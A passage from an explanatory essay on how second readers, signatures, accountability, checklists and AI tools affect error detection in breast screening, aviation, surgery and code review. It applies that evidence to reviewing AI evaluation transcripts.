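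Blinding mostly affected false alarms. After arbitration, blinded centres recalled 3.96% of women and unblinded centres 4.16%, and 22.1% of recalled women had cancer in blinded centres compared with 20.6% in unblinded ones. The two groups detected almost the same share of cancers. Some of the difference in recalls probably comes from the centres, because first readers, who had no verdict to copy, also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded. However, Cooper and colleagues found a similar difference in recalls within six centres that used both methods.

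Blinding second readers seems to matter more when nobody arbitrates disagreements. Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch study in which every disagreement led to a recall. Screening detected 83.1% of cancers with blinded second readers and 75.5% with unblinded ones, but blinding also produced more false alarms. When the first reader misses a cancer, a second reader who defers to that decision prevents a recall that could have found it, so the unblinded readers may have been copying decisions not to recall as well as decisions to recall.

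Even blinded readers tend to miss the same cancers. In Cooper and colleagues' figures, first readers in blinded centres caught 74% of all cancers found at screening or within three years, and second readers caught 78%. If their misses were independent, second readers would have caught about 78% of the cancers that first readers missed, but the programme caught 27% of them. Many of the rest were probably invisible at the time or had not yet developed, and arbitration may have dismissed others.

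### Why radiologists gain more than nurses

Some of the contrast comes from how researchers measured the benefit. Counting the cancers that only a second reader found can never give a result below zero. In the Sydney hospital, researchers compared checked doses with other, unchecked doses, so the check could have looked harmful. The screening figures also treat the first reader's performance as that of someone working alone, although that reader knew a colleague would look too. Coolen and colleagues admit that radiologists might read differently without a second reader. A lone reader in England would need to catch about 10% more cancers to make up for the missing second reader. That is possible, given how much better the less experienced nurses in the 2026 trial did alone.

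I would not expect this to explain everything, since the two jobs also differ in what the second person does.

Examining the evidence afresh seems to matter more in a second check than hiding the first verdict. A second reader raised the number of cancers found by about 9% in centres where the first reader's verdict was hidden and about 10% in centres where it was not. A radiologist who can see the first verdict still has to examine the images, whereas a nurse who hears "five units of insulin" can agree without recalculating anything.

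Nurses can also check the right step and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that reached the simulated patient although a double check could have stopped them. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong.

Working conditions probably matter too. Mammogram readers in England must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and reading them is their job. A second nurse usually has to leave other work, and *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and a shortage of available colleagues among the main obstacles. If two radiologists disagree, someone else decides, whereas a nurse has to contradict, in person, a colleague who is waiting to give the medicine. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't say which matters most.

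If the second reviewer of an AI evaluation joins a call, hears why the result is sound and agrees, the check resembles the primed checks in Sydney. It is closer to breast screening if both reviewers read the transcripts, record their verdicts separately and send disagreements to a third person. Even then, the team lacks the biopsies and later diagnoses that eventually reveal many of the screening readers' mistakes.

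Screening programmes gained 8% to 13% from a second reader, which also suggests a smaller benefit than the 25% increase in defects caught in the simple calculation for two reviewers of 1,000 transcripts. If a second reviewer took ten minutes per transcript and found extra defects at the English screening rate of one per 1,284 readings, each additional defect would take about 214 hours to find.

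## What do signatures and checklists change?

Reading every transcript a second time takes a lot of reviewers' time, so organisations also try to improve each review. They can restrict who may sign, warn reviewers that they will have to defend their verdict, or give them a checklist. Engineers and doctors have long used these measures, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Who may sign

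*Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, in the US federal regulations (eCFR), requires each American airline to list the maintenance jobs that could endanger an aircraft if done badly or with the wrong parts. A trained and authorised inspector must check these jobs, and section 121.371 bars anyone who did the work from inspecting it.

The rules also prevent a maintenance supervisor who wants the aircraft back in service from overruling the inspector. Inspectors report to a separate inspection unit, and only that unit's supervisors, or a manager responsible for both inspection and maintenance, may overrule them. But the inspection isn't necessarily an independent check, because these rules don't stop the inspector from first asking the mechanic whether the job went well.

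Another rule deals with repeated mistakes. On some routes a twin-engined aircraft flies far from any airport, so its two engines must not fail for the same reason. A mechanic who misunderstands a procedure could make the same mistake on both. Airlines must therefore avoid working on two similar critical systems during one maintenance visit. If they can't, they must use a different mechanic for each system or have a second qualified person supervise. They must then test the systems on the ground, which can reveal a mistake that both people would have made.

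DO-178C, the main standard for software in airliners, requires a separate reviewer for only some tasks. It has five levels, from A, where a software failure could cause a crash, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. At Level A, developers must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them "with independence". This means that someone other than an item's author verifies it, or a tool does an equivalent check. The number with independence falls to 18 at Level B, 5 at Level C and 2 at Level D.

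IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants, sets out degrees of independence between the assessor and the work. Its four safety integrity levels describe how reliable the system has to be.

| Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | A person not responsible for the work |
| 2 | A separate person or a separate department |
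| 3 | A separate department or a separate organisation |
| 4 (highest) | A separate organisation |

At levels 2 and 3, the choice depends on matters such as how new and complicated the design is.

### Do the grades of independence work?

These grades seem to rest on engineering judgement. No published study appears to have given the same work to a colleague, another department and an outside organisation and compared how many faults each one found. Accident records can't easily replace such a study, because the most dangerous systems have the most independent assessors but also the most testing and the most careful design. If these systems rarely fail, any of those could be the reason.

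In Shryane's railway experiment, differences in method mattered far more than differences between people. This gives some reason to doubt IEC 61508's grades, which concern who employs the assessor. An outside organisation that reads the same processed logs as the developers can easily miss the same defect.

Separate employment probably helps more with defects that reviewers can see but would rather not report. An engineer may hesitate to delay a release that their manager has promised to customers, while an assessor from another organisation has less reason to hesitate. The airline rule on overruling inspectors addresses the same problem. An AI company that appoints a reviewer from another team but lets the evaluation's manager override them has adopted only the less useful part of the airline system.

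A company could test this by planting defects in transcripts and having colleagues, another department and an outside firm all review the same set. The company would learn which reviewers find more defects, but not which ones keep quiet under pressure, because nobody has a stake in a planted defect.

### Having to justify a verdict

*Check the box!*, a study of AI tools in hiring, distinguishes responsibility (the duty to do a task) from accountability (the obligation to explain and justify a decision). A signature records who is responsible, but it creates much less accountability if the person signing knows nobody will ever ask about it.

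In a 1983 experiment on accountability, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had volunteers read the evidence in a murder case and judge the defendant. Their judgements depended too much on whichever evidence they read first, unless they had been told beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict. Telling them after they had read the evidence didn't help, presumably because they had already read it carelessly.

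*Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* cites further studies in which accountability reduced bias only when people knew before the task that they would be held accountable, and when the bias came from overlooking relevant information or paying too little attention to how they were deciding. That seems plausible, since accountability can make people try harder but can't teach them anything. A reviewer who expects questions may read passages they would otherwise skip, but will still miss a fault that leaves no trace in the transcript.

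People tend to consider more alternatives, and to criticise their own reasoning in advance, when they don't fully know what their audience wants to hear, according to *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers*. A reviewer who knows that the release manager wants a pass can prepare most easily by thinking of arguments for passing.

The effect of accountability can also depend on what people have to justify. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which volunteers made simulated investments for somebody else. Those who expected to explain how they had decided made fewer choices that served themselves at the other person's expense than those who expected to explain the likely outcome. A reviewer could explain how they had decided by answering a question like "Which transcripts did you read, and how did you check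 the grader?"

However, these effects aren't dependable. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that neither kind of accountability significantly improved people's moral judgements. It also cites one meta-analysis in which the effect on performance ratings varied greatly with who held the raters accountable and how, and another in which the effect depended on the task's complexity. Nearly all of this research is also about opinions or choices, whereas a reviewer has to find errors.

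### Better judgement or more caution

Accountability can also make people reluctant to give approval. In a 1994 experiment, Tetlock and Boettger asked volunteers whether a drug that would help many patients but harm some should be on sale. Volunteers who expected to have to justify their decisions were warier of approving a drug that was not yet on the market, and more inclined to delay the decision or pass it to someone else. Few people are blamed when patients miss the benefits of a drug that never went on sale.

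An organisation that counts only the defects caught can mistake a more cautious reviewer for a better one. Suppose the reviewer in the 1,000-transcript example has to defend every sign-off to a committee, and now catches 18 of the 20 defects instead of 15. The reviewer has improved if false alarms have stayed at 49, but has only lowered their threshold for flagging defects if false alarms have risen to 147.

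If the organisation only wants more caution, it can ask the reviewer to flag more readily. Accountability can also make reviewers less cautious, since a reviewer who has to explain every delay to an impatient manager has a reason to flag less.

In a well-known 2012 paper, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top, before starting, than if they signed at the bottom. They failed to replicate the effect in 2020. The next year, other researchers found strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the data in one of the original experiments, which used mileage figures that customers had reported to a car insurer. The journal retracted the paper. So there is no good reason to expect that moving the signature line would make reviews more honest. This doesn't undermine Tetlock's finding, which was about people who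 knew before they began that somebody would question them.

### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The strongest claims for checklists come from surgery. In 2007 and 2008, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). Surgical teams went through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. They confirmed, for example, that they had the right patient, had given any antibiotics needed and had accounted for every sponge.

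After deaths fell by nearly half, Britain's National Health Service started a national programme within weeks, and Ontario made hospitals publish how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, then compared the three months before and the three months after 101 Ontario hospitals introduced the checklist.

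| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

The fall in deaths in Ontario was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), but the checklist may still have reduced deaths. At Ontario's death rate, the interval runs from about 150 fewer deaths in three months to about 20 more. A benefit near the middle of that range would easily justify a few minutes of talking before each operation. But the result rules out anything like the halving of deaths in the eight hospitals.

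Supporters of the checklist blamed the way Ontario had introduced it. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes an editorial in which Lucian Leape wrote that patients benefit when staff do what the checklist calls for, and that ticking the boxes achieves nothing. The report that Ontario's hospitals used the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 came from the hospitals themselves. Atul Gawande, who co-wrote the eight-hospital study, pointed to Britain, where hospitals had also reported almost universal use. When researchers watched, staff followed the critical elements in only 9% of cases, according to The Incidental Economist's *When checklists work and when they don’t*. Gawande also thought three months was too short and criticised the lack of team training.

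The complaint about training is only partly fair. Ontario did not require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or special intervention. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and may have been keener on it, did no better than the rest.

Urbach and colleagues replied in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) that critics had hardly considered whether the first study was wrong. Earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. Many items on the checklist, such as monitoring the patient's oxygen, had also been routine in North America for years. And a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the checklist from the effects of everything else that changed. In the eight hospitals, the share of patients who received all six tracked safety measures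 rose only from 34% to 57%, which seems a modest change for such a large drop in deaths.

But besides the checklist, each of the eight hospitals had a local leader, support from management, a full-time data collector and information about its own weaknesses. None had held formal team briefings before. The two studies' results on deaths in rich countries also differ less than the headline figures suggest, because deaths in the four richer hospitals fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could be due to chance. Complications there did fall clearly, from 10.3% to 7.1%. Ontario's figures for complications came from administrative records, which are less reliable than following each patient.

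In 2015, Haugen and colleagues published a stronger test, in which surgical units in two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. A checklist that staff follow therefore probably prevents harm, though the claim that it halves deaths looks too strong.

Comparing patients whose staff completed the checklist with those whose staff did not would be misleading, because staff tend to skip it in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where deaths fell sharply among patients with a fully completed checklist but not among the others. Similarly, an AI company might find fewer problems in evaluations with a completed checklist only because its teams skip the checklist when rushed.

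A completed sign-off form is weak evidence that anybody did the work. It is safer to ask reviewers for something they can only produce by doing the work. For example, a reviewer could attach the recomputed scores instead of ticking "grader checked".

### Checklists for finding errors

The surgical checklist mostly reminds people to do things, but a reviewer needs one that helps them notice someone else's mistakes. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, eight medical physicists looked for planted errors in radiotherapy plans, which set out where and how strongly to irradiate a tumour. They found 27 of 40 errors (68%) without a checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with one.

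Two physicists who each caught 68% of errors would catch about 89% between them if their misses were independent. One physicist with a checklist did almost as well. However, all eight physicists worked without the checklist first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In a second experiment, separate groups of trainees worked with and without a revised checklist. Those with it found 70% of errors and those without it found 53%, but there were only 14 trainees and the difference was not statistically significant.

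Doctors have had mixed results with checklists for diagnosis. Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, found 14 studies that measured whether a checklist reduced errors. Seven found an improvement, six found none and one had mixed results. Four of the five studies that compared performance before and after the checklist reported a significant improvement, compared with two of the six randomised trials, which are a stronger design.

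Checklists of actions to take seemed to work better for doctors than checklists of things to think about. Five of seven studies of action checklists found fewer errors, compared with four of ten studies of the other kind. One action checklist, for reading electrocardiograms, included calculating the heart rate and then measuring particular intervals. In a randomised trial, doctors who used it corrected 27% of their errors, while those without it corrected 4%. Advice to "consider other explanations" is harder to act on. But three of the five successful studies of action checklists tested this same electrocardiogram checklist, and some studies count in both groups, so the pattern is only suggestive.

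Another trial is relevant to long transcripts. Doctors reading X-rays with several abnormalities found 50.1% of the abnormalities with a checklist and 41.9% without one. The Boeing inspectors who stopped looking after finding a large crack had a similar problem. A checklist gives people a reason to keep looking after the first discovery.

Software engineers have tested checklists on material that is more like an AI evaluation, with less encouraging results. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers with a checklist found about 35% of the defects in a program, and reviewers without one found about 43%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two groups were similar in effort and false alarms. Two earlier experiments on software requirements, by Porter and Votta and by Lanubile and Visaggio, found no advantage for checklists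 either.

One alternative is perspective-based reading, in which each reviewer reads as someone who will use the document. A reviewer reading as a tester might try to write test cases from the requirements, and would get stuck where a requirement is missing or ambiguous. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) lists several experiments in which reviewers found more defects with this method than with a checklist or other methods, including one with professional developers. But in an experiment by Sabaliauskaite and colleagues on design documents, readers found 70% of defects with a checklist and 69% with perspectives, though the checklist took longer.

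Checklists therefore look most useful when the likely faults are known and a reviewer can test for each one. A good item for an AI evaluation would be "choose ten failed runs and confirm that the grader scored them". A reviewer can do this in an hour, and it could have exposed the fault in Liu's airline results. An item such as "is the score valid?" only restates the reviewer's job. Even a good list covers only faults that somebody has thought of, so reviewers also need time to read without one.

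### STREAM and published model reports

STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, is a different kind of checklist because it covers what a company tells its readers. McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote it, consulted 23 experts and produced a three-page template for companies to fill in. Under STREAM, a company should report the details of the test, an example question, human scores for comparison, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what the results meant. A company may withhold dangerous details if it gives them to an independent third party that vouches for them publicly.

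*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three authors had also worked on the standard. Two of them rated most of the tests separately, then met with the third to settle disagreements. They sent their conclusions to the companies for comment.

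Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, another 8 were met only in part, and 7 were not met by any report. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities, or the specific results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Each report also fell well short of the best practice of all three combined. For their best-documented tests, the reports at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria (o3), 11 of 23 (Claude Opus 4) and 5 of 19 (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

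These were among the most detailed reports available, so other companies were probably doing worse. They are also well over a year old, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was already becoming more detailed.

Missing details can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a test of practical virology, the same as its earlier model o1, which suggests no progress. OpenAI stated that the model had to pick one right answer from several options. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to identify every right answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The 59% may have been accurate, but the single-answer version was probably too easy to tell the two models apart. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have mentioned it.

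A complete report can also be wrong. Even if Liu's airline leaderboard had published the model versions, the number of runs and a margin of error for every score, its ranking would still have been wrong.

Some items on the list do more to prevent errors because a company can't answer them well without extra work. The STREAM items on what result would have changed the conclusion, and on whether the company wrote this down in advance, give staff a reason to decide on that result before they see the scores. The item on whether anybody compared an automated grader with human graders may prompt somebody to make the comparison. In Liu's case, that comparison would have exposed the fault only if the human graders had graded conversations that the automated grader skipped.

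## What happens to review when software does part of it?

With a checklist, people still do all the reading. Software can do some of it, and very large evaluations almost have to use it, because nobody could have read the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search. How much software helps depends on which part of the work it does and whether people check less carefully when they use it.

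### Four jobs for a tool

A tool can do four jobs in a review, and each can introduce its own errors.

| The tool's job | Errors it can introduce |
|---|---|
| Choosing what people review | Nobody looks at the defects it filters out |
| Marking suspected defects | People overlook unmarked defects and accept wrong marks |
| Giving an independent verdict | It adds false alarms, and people may overrule it when it is right |
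| Replacing a reviewer | Nobody catches what that person would have caught |

Many systems do more than one of these jobs. In OpenAI's audit of coding tasks, for example, software helped choose which tasks engineers reviewed and later gave the engineers its own analysis.

Filtering errors, in which software withholds a transcript that reviewers should have seen, are the hardest to notice. If one reviewer misses a defect, another reading the same transcript may catch it, but adding reviewers doesn't help if none of them receives the transcript.

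Suppose a tool is as good as the reviewer of the 1,000 transcripts. It catches 75% of the 20 defects and flags 5% of the sound transcripts, and its misses are independent of the reviewer's. The table also includes a looser setting that flags 95% of defects and 25% of sound transcripts.

| How the team uses the tool | Transcripts a person reads | Defects caught (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1,000 | 15.0 |
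| Tool selects transcripts, normal setting | 64 | 11.3 |
| Tool selects transcripts, loose setting | 264 | 14.3 |
| Person reads everything, then sees the tool's flags | 1,000 | 18.8 |
| Tool replaces the person | 0 | 15.0 |

At the normal setting, the filter misses a quarter of the defects, so reviewers never see them. At the loose setting, which flags more items, it misses only one defect and still cuts the reading from 167 hours to 44. A team that uses a tool as a filter should therefore choose a loose setting. The table leaves out marking because its effect depends on how reviewers react to the marks.

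Checking what a filter has discarded is difficult. The loose filter discards 736 transcripts, one of which is defective. If the team reads 100 of these at random and finds nothing wrong, nearly 3% of the discarded transcripts could still be defective, which is more than the 2% in the original batch. Planted defects give a better test, because the team can run 100 of them through the filter and count how many it discards.

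It may also be too optimistic to assume that software and human reviewers miss errors independently. A tool that read Liu's airline records would probably have attributed the grader's actions to the agent, just as a person would.

### Cancers in scans tagged as normal

The best evidence on all four jobs comes from breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers about 462,000 women screened at 12 sites in Germany, which also uses double reading. Radiologists at these sites could use an AI system from the company Vara, which tagged 57% of scans as normal.

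Radiologists still read the scans that the system tagged as normal, but they spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds on scans it left unclassified. They found 20 cancers in the scans tagged as normal, about 1% of the 1,679 cancers among women whose radiologists used the AI. Screening would have missed all 20 if the system had removed those scans from the worklist. The true number could be higher, because the radiologists spent less time on these scans and may have missed some cancers themselves.

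Even so, filtering would have reduced cancer detection only slightly. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, screening with AI would still have found 16.7% more cancers than screening without it. When radiologists read everything, the increase was 17.6% (6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.7 without it).

Those increases are less certain than they look. The radiologists decided for each scan whether to use the AI, and they used it more often on scans it had tagged as normal. The raw rates differed by only 0.4 per 1,000 (6.4 versus 6.0), so more than half of the advantage comes from the statistical adjustment for these choices. About 60% of the extra cancers (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, some of which would never have caused harm. Vara employees also took part in the study.

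### One radiologist with AI in place of two

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided the problem of radiologists choosing when to use the tool by randomly assigning 105,934 women to screening with AI or to ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

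In the trial described in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, so the software replaced the second reader for most women. It also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists saw on scans that scored 8 or more. This arrangement reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

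| | Screening with AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They matter because they include the cancers that radiologists missed. The AI group had 12% fewer, which Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported as a reduction due to AI.

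The trial doesn't prove that. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the effect of AI on interval cancers might be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers designed the trial to show non-inferiority, which means that the new method is not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case a 20% increase. The top of the interval falls just below that margin, so the trial succeeded, but this shouldn't reassure a reader who would not accept an 18% increase. Gommers said that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

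The difference in sensitivity is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.031), but it is partly due to the way sensitivity rises when screening finds more cancers, even if no fewer appear later. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and that about 82 interval cancers appeared later with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Apart from chance, the most likely explanation is that most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some may be dangerous cancers caught early, and others may never have harmed anyone.

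The trial also can't show which of the software's tasks produced the benefit, because it had no group in which a single radiologist worked without AI or two radiologists read every scan with it.

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists and an AI system all read mammograms from 55,581 women, so researchers could compare different combinations of readers. Sossavi and colleagues report the results.

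| Readers | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% |
| One radiologist and AI | 4.70 | 2.80% |
| Two radiologists and AI | 4.84 | 3.1% |
| AI alone | 4.43 | 1.55% |

When AI was already reading the scans, a second radiologist raised the number of cancers found by only about 3%, compared with 8% to 13% in the screening programmes without AI. A good tool can therefore make a second human reviewer less valuable, because it has already found many of the defects that reviewer would have caught.

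Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies with about a million screenings and found almost no difference in cancer detection between AI-supported and ordinary reading (ratio 1.01, confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). When AI selected the scans for people to read, initial readings fell by 44% to 70%. However, most of the studies were simulations that combined the AI's verdicts with radiologists' past decisions. Those radiologists did not have the tool, so the simulations can't show whether they would have checked less carefully with it.

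### When people overrule a correct tool

If a tool gives its own verdict, somebody has to decide the cases where it differs from a human reviewer's. Warren, Venton and colleagues studied this step in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), using the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres. A Google system replaced the second reader, and pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers arbitrated the cases that needed it. Several of the authors work for Google.

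After arbitration, one reader with AI did about as well as two human readers, catching 49.2% of cancers compared with 48.0%. Both figures are low because they count cancers that appeared up to 39 months after screening, many of which nobody could have seen at the time.

The AI had flagged many more of these later cancers than the second human reader, but most of that advantage disappeared in arbitration.

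| Share of cancers flagged | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI, before arbitration | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer. They often had a good reason. Expert readers had recorded the cancer's true location in 84 of these cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who looked there would have seen healthy tissue. But in another 24 cases, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still dismissed it.

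The arbitrators also had to reject many false alarms. Before arbitration, the reader and the AI between them flagged about 12% of women without cancer, while two human readers flagged about 9%. Arbitration reduced both figures to between 3% and 4%. People who spend most of their time dismissing a tool's flags will probably dismiss some correct ones too.

A tool for reviewing transcripts could have the same problem. If it gives a defective transcript a high suspicion score but points to the wrong line, a reviewer who reads that line may clear the transcript. The tool should therefore name the evidence for each flag, and the team should count how often reviewers reject correct flags as well as how often the tool raises false alarms.

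Replacing the second reader also moved work to the arbitrators. The number of ordinary readings halved, but arbitrations rose by 53%. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, they rose by 142%. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by about 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. An organisation with plenty of junior reviewers and only one experienced arbitrator might not benefit.

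### Automation bias on circuit boards and welds

When software marks suspected defects, it can change how carefully people look. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a tool's output instead of checking for oneself, leads people to miss defects the tool didn't mark and to accept marks that are wrong.

In *Lean back or lean in?*, 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards and marked the defects. Every defect in the first three quarters of the session had a mark, but five in the last quarter did not.

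Students working with the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. The miss rate was 34% with the robot and 15% without it, although both groups looked at about 90% of each picture and took about the same time. The experiment was small, and the difference would fall just short of significance in a two-sided test, based on the published test statistic.

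The marks still helped overall. They covered 91 of the 96 defects, and the students missed about 34% of the other five, or fewer than two. Students working alone missed about 20%, or 19 of the 96. If people relied on a worse tool just as much, it would have to miss about 60% of the defects before they did no better with it than alone (0.6 × 0.34 ≈ 20%). So automation bias made the human check less effective, but it didn't make the tool harmful. It would matter more if the few defects that a tool misses were the most serious ones.

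Bertović also studied automated aids, and her results were less favourable to them. She asked 70 trainees in non-destructive testing to check a report on welds in a nuclear waste canister, supposedly written by software. She had prepared the report herself and put in seven errors: three missing indications, two wrong sizes and two false alarms. The trainees accepted about half of these errors, and every trainee accepted at least one. Those who let more of the missing indications pass had also zoomed in on the images less often and taken fewer measurements.

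The trainees also made some of the tool's correct results wrong. They raised the share of indications detected from 91% to 94%, but lowered the share sized correctly from 94% to 86%. Bertović suspects that they misapplied a complicated measuring rule.

Everyone in this experiment had the report, so the results can't show how many of the errors came from relying on the tool. The trainees may have found the task hard. Experience may not protect people from relying too much on automation, since Bertović cites a 1996 study in which more expert pilots relied more on automated cues.

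Telling people that a tool makes mistakes seems to have little effect. Half of Bertović's trainees read that the software was almost always correct, and the other half read that it was not always correct. Both groups rated its performance about the same afterwards. In earlier research she cites, people checked more after they had seen the tool fail during training. A company could train reviewers on transcripts in which its tool missed a serious defect.

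### AI critics and code review

Reviewing code is closer to reviewing transcripts, because a reader has to work out whether a long text does what it should. In 2024, OpenAI tested an early tool for this, a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT that was trained to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the tool alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

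Today's models are far more capable, but recent research on AI code review provides more evidence about workload than about missed bugs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues usually review before they are added to the shared code. The company reached the target ten months later. By then, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

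Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. An approval without comment, like a completed sign-off form, doesn't show whether anybody read the change carefully.

He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that engineers later reversed or had to fix. That is encouraging, and the automated reviewers may well have caught what busy people missed. But these measures count only the faults that somebody noticed, and a design fault may go unnoticed for years. A fault in a safety evaluation could also be missing from such records until somebody misuses the model.

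Other companies and projects report similar pressure. In a survey of 239 developers, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that 78% had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source projects for AI research, people formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The median gap between these and pull requests with signs of AI use was about 8 percentage points, but it disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code.

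Adding an AI reviewer doesn't seem to solve the workload problem. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Those who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests. Developers with the largest backlogs may be the most likely to try the tools, so this result doesn't show that the tools are useless.

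The survey also suggests that AI changes what people review. Of the developers who answered, 71% agreed that they now focus more on higher-level concerns, such as a change's design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. That division of labour could work well if the tool reliably catches small faults. But a small fault can decide the result of an AI evaluation, as when the CORE-Bench grader rejected a correctly rounded number.

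Companies and open-source organisations disagree about how much code review to leave to software. Newman and colleagues report that StrongDM, a software company, forbids people to review the code its agents write, while guidelines from Debian, an open-source project, require human review of every pull request. They recommend a less drastic change than StrongDM's, in which authors must respond to an AI review before asking a colleague for one. The colleague then sees fewer obvious faults, and the author does more of the work. For an AI evaluation, this would mean running automated checks on the grader and the logs before asking anyone to sign off.

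### Judging before seeing the tool's verdict

A team could hide the tool's flags until reviewers have recorded their own verdicts, as it would hide a colleague's. The German system worked partly this way. A radiologist first read the scan without any marks. If the radiologist judged it normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

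Alerts appeared for 2,233 of 260,739 women, or fewer than one in 100. Radiologists accepted about half of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts, whereas second readers in England read 1,284 mammograms for each extra cancer they found. The comparison favors the software, because the other German radiologist might have found some of those 204 cancers anyway.

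This looks promising, but it doesn't show that judging first is better, because Eisemann and colleagues did not compare it with showing the marks from the start. The first reading was also not fully independent. Radiologists could see which scans the software had tagged as normal, so the lack of a tag was a hint to look harder. Nobody knows how many cancers were among the alerts the radiologists rejected. Some may have been reluctant to change their minds after just judging a scan normal.

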